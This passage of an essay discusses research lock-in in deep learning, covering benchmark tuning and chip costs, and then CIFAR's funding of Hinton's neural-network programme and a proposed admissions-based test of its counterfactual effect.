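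Attention from researchers can create lock-in too. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes how a recognised type of model attracts more follow-up work and tuning, which improves its results and makes it look inherently better. If a popular design scores 80 untuned and 85 after years of tuning, a new design that scores 82 untuned will seem worse, although it started higher. Image generation had roughly this kind of lock-in when researchers improved GANs and left diffusion models undeveloped for about five years.

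Chips could make the next lock-in last longer. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and says that it pays off only if people use it for more than three years. Manufacturers therefore prefer designs that already sell. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware tuned to transformers could hold back alternatives such as diffusion models for text, but it does not measure the loss. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers also influence the hardware, because those who write software for unusual chips create a market for them.

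The known cases of lock-in in deep learning ended after some years. But people can recognise a lock-in only after a better alternative has succeeded, so the known cases exclude any that are still in place.

### Keeping an unpopular field alive

People also train students, persuade funders and give colleagues a reason to stay. Neural networks were already in disrepute when Hinton began his graduate work in 1972, according to *Neural Net Worth* in Communications of the ACM, and they were out of favour again around 2000. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) supported him in both decades when he most needed it. He told CIFAR that he moved to Canada in 1987 partly because it had offered him a fellowship.

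In 2004 CIFAR accepted a proposal from Hinton, Bengio and others for a programme on Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, which Hinton led for ten years. Its members included Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, whom Communications of the ACM and many others credit with the conceptual breakthroughs behind deep learning. Sandusky (2024), in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, also lists Andrew Ng and Max Welling, a co-inventor of the variational autoencoder, as early members. The programme's first summer school, in 2005, had 28 participants, and the school has since had more than 2,700.

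CIFAR compiled this impressive list itself, and it chose researchers for its programme who were already good. Farrow (2019), in *Turing Award honours CIFAR's 'pioneers of AI'*, writes that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun "came together at CIFAR in 2004". But LeCun had already worked in Hinton's laboratory in the 1980s and with Bengio at Bell Labs in the 1990s. A Canadian government research council also funded Hinton. Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland, outside the programme, kept working on neural networks through the same years, when they were unpopular.

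Citations would be a poor measure of the programme's effect, because a close network can raise its members' citations without making any discovery happen sooner. Schmidhuber complains in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* that the three "CIFAR-funded collaborators" cite each other heavily. The CIFAR-10 photographs are also weak evidence of the programme's effect. OpenUM's *Impact of the CIFAR Datasets on the development of deep learning* reports a study that found them crucial to the field's early development, but another collection of small pictures might have worked as well.

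A participant in Wentworth's discussion suggested that funding could provide good evidence of a counterfactual effect. If a funder starts a large programme in a neglected field and major advances follow, the programme probably mattered, unless the funder had seen the advances coming. CIFAR's programme fits this pattern, but to rule out that CIFAR foresaw the advances, a researcher would need to know what the members would have done without the money: which of their other grant applications failed, which students they could not have paid, and who was about to change fields.

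The summer school allows a cleaner test because admission was competitive. A researcher could compare the applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected, and count how many in each group still worked on neural networks five years later. One year of applicants would be too few. If 60% of 28 accepted students and 40% of 28 rejected ones had stayed in the field, the difference of 20 points would be only 1.5 times its standard error, which chance could easily produce. With four years of similar classes, the same difference would be three times its standard error, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.
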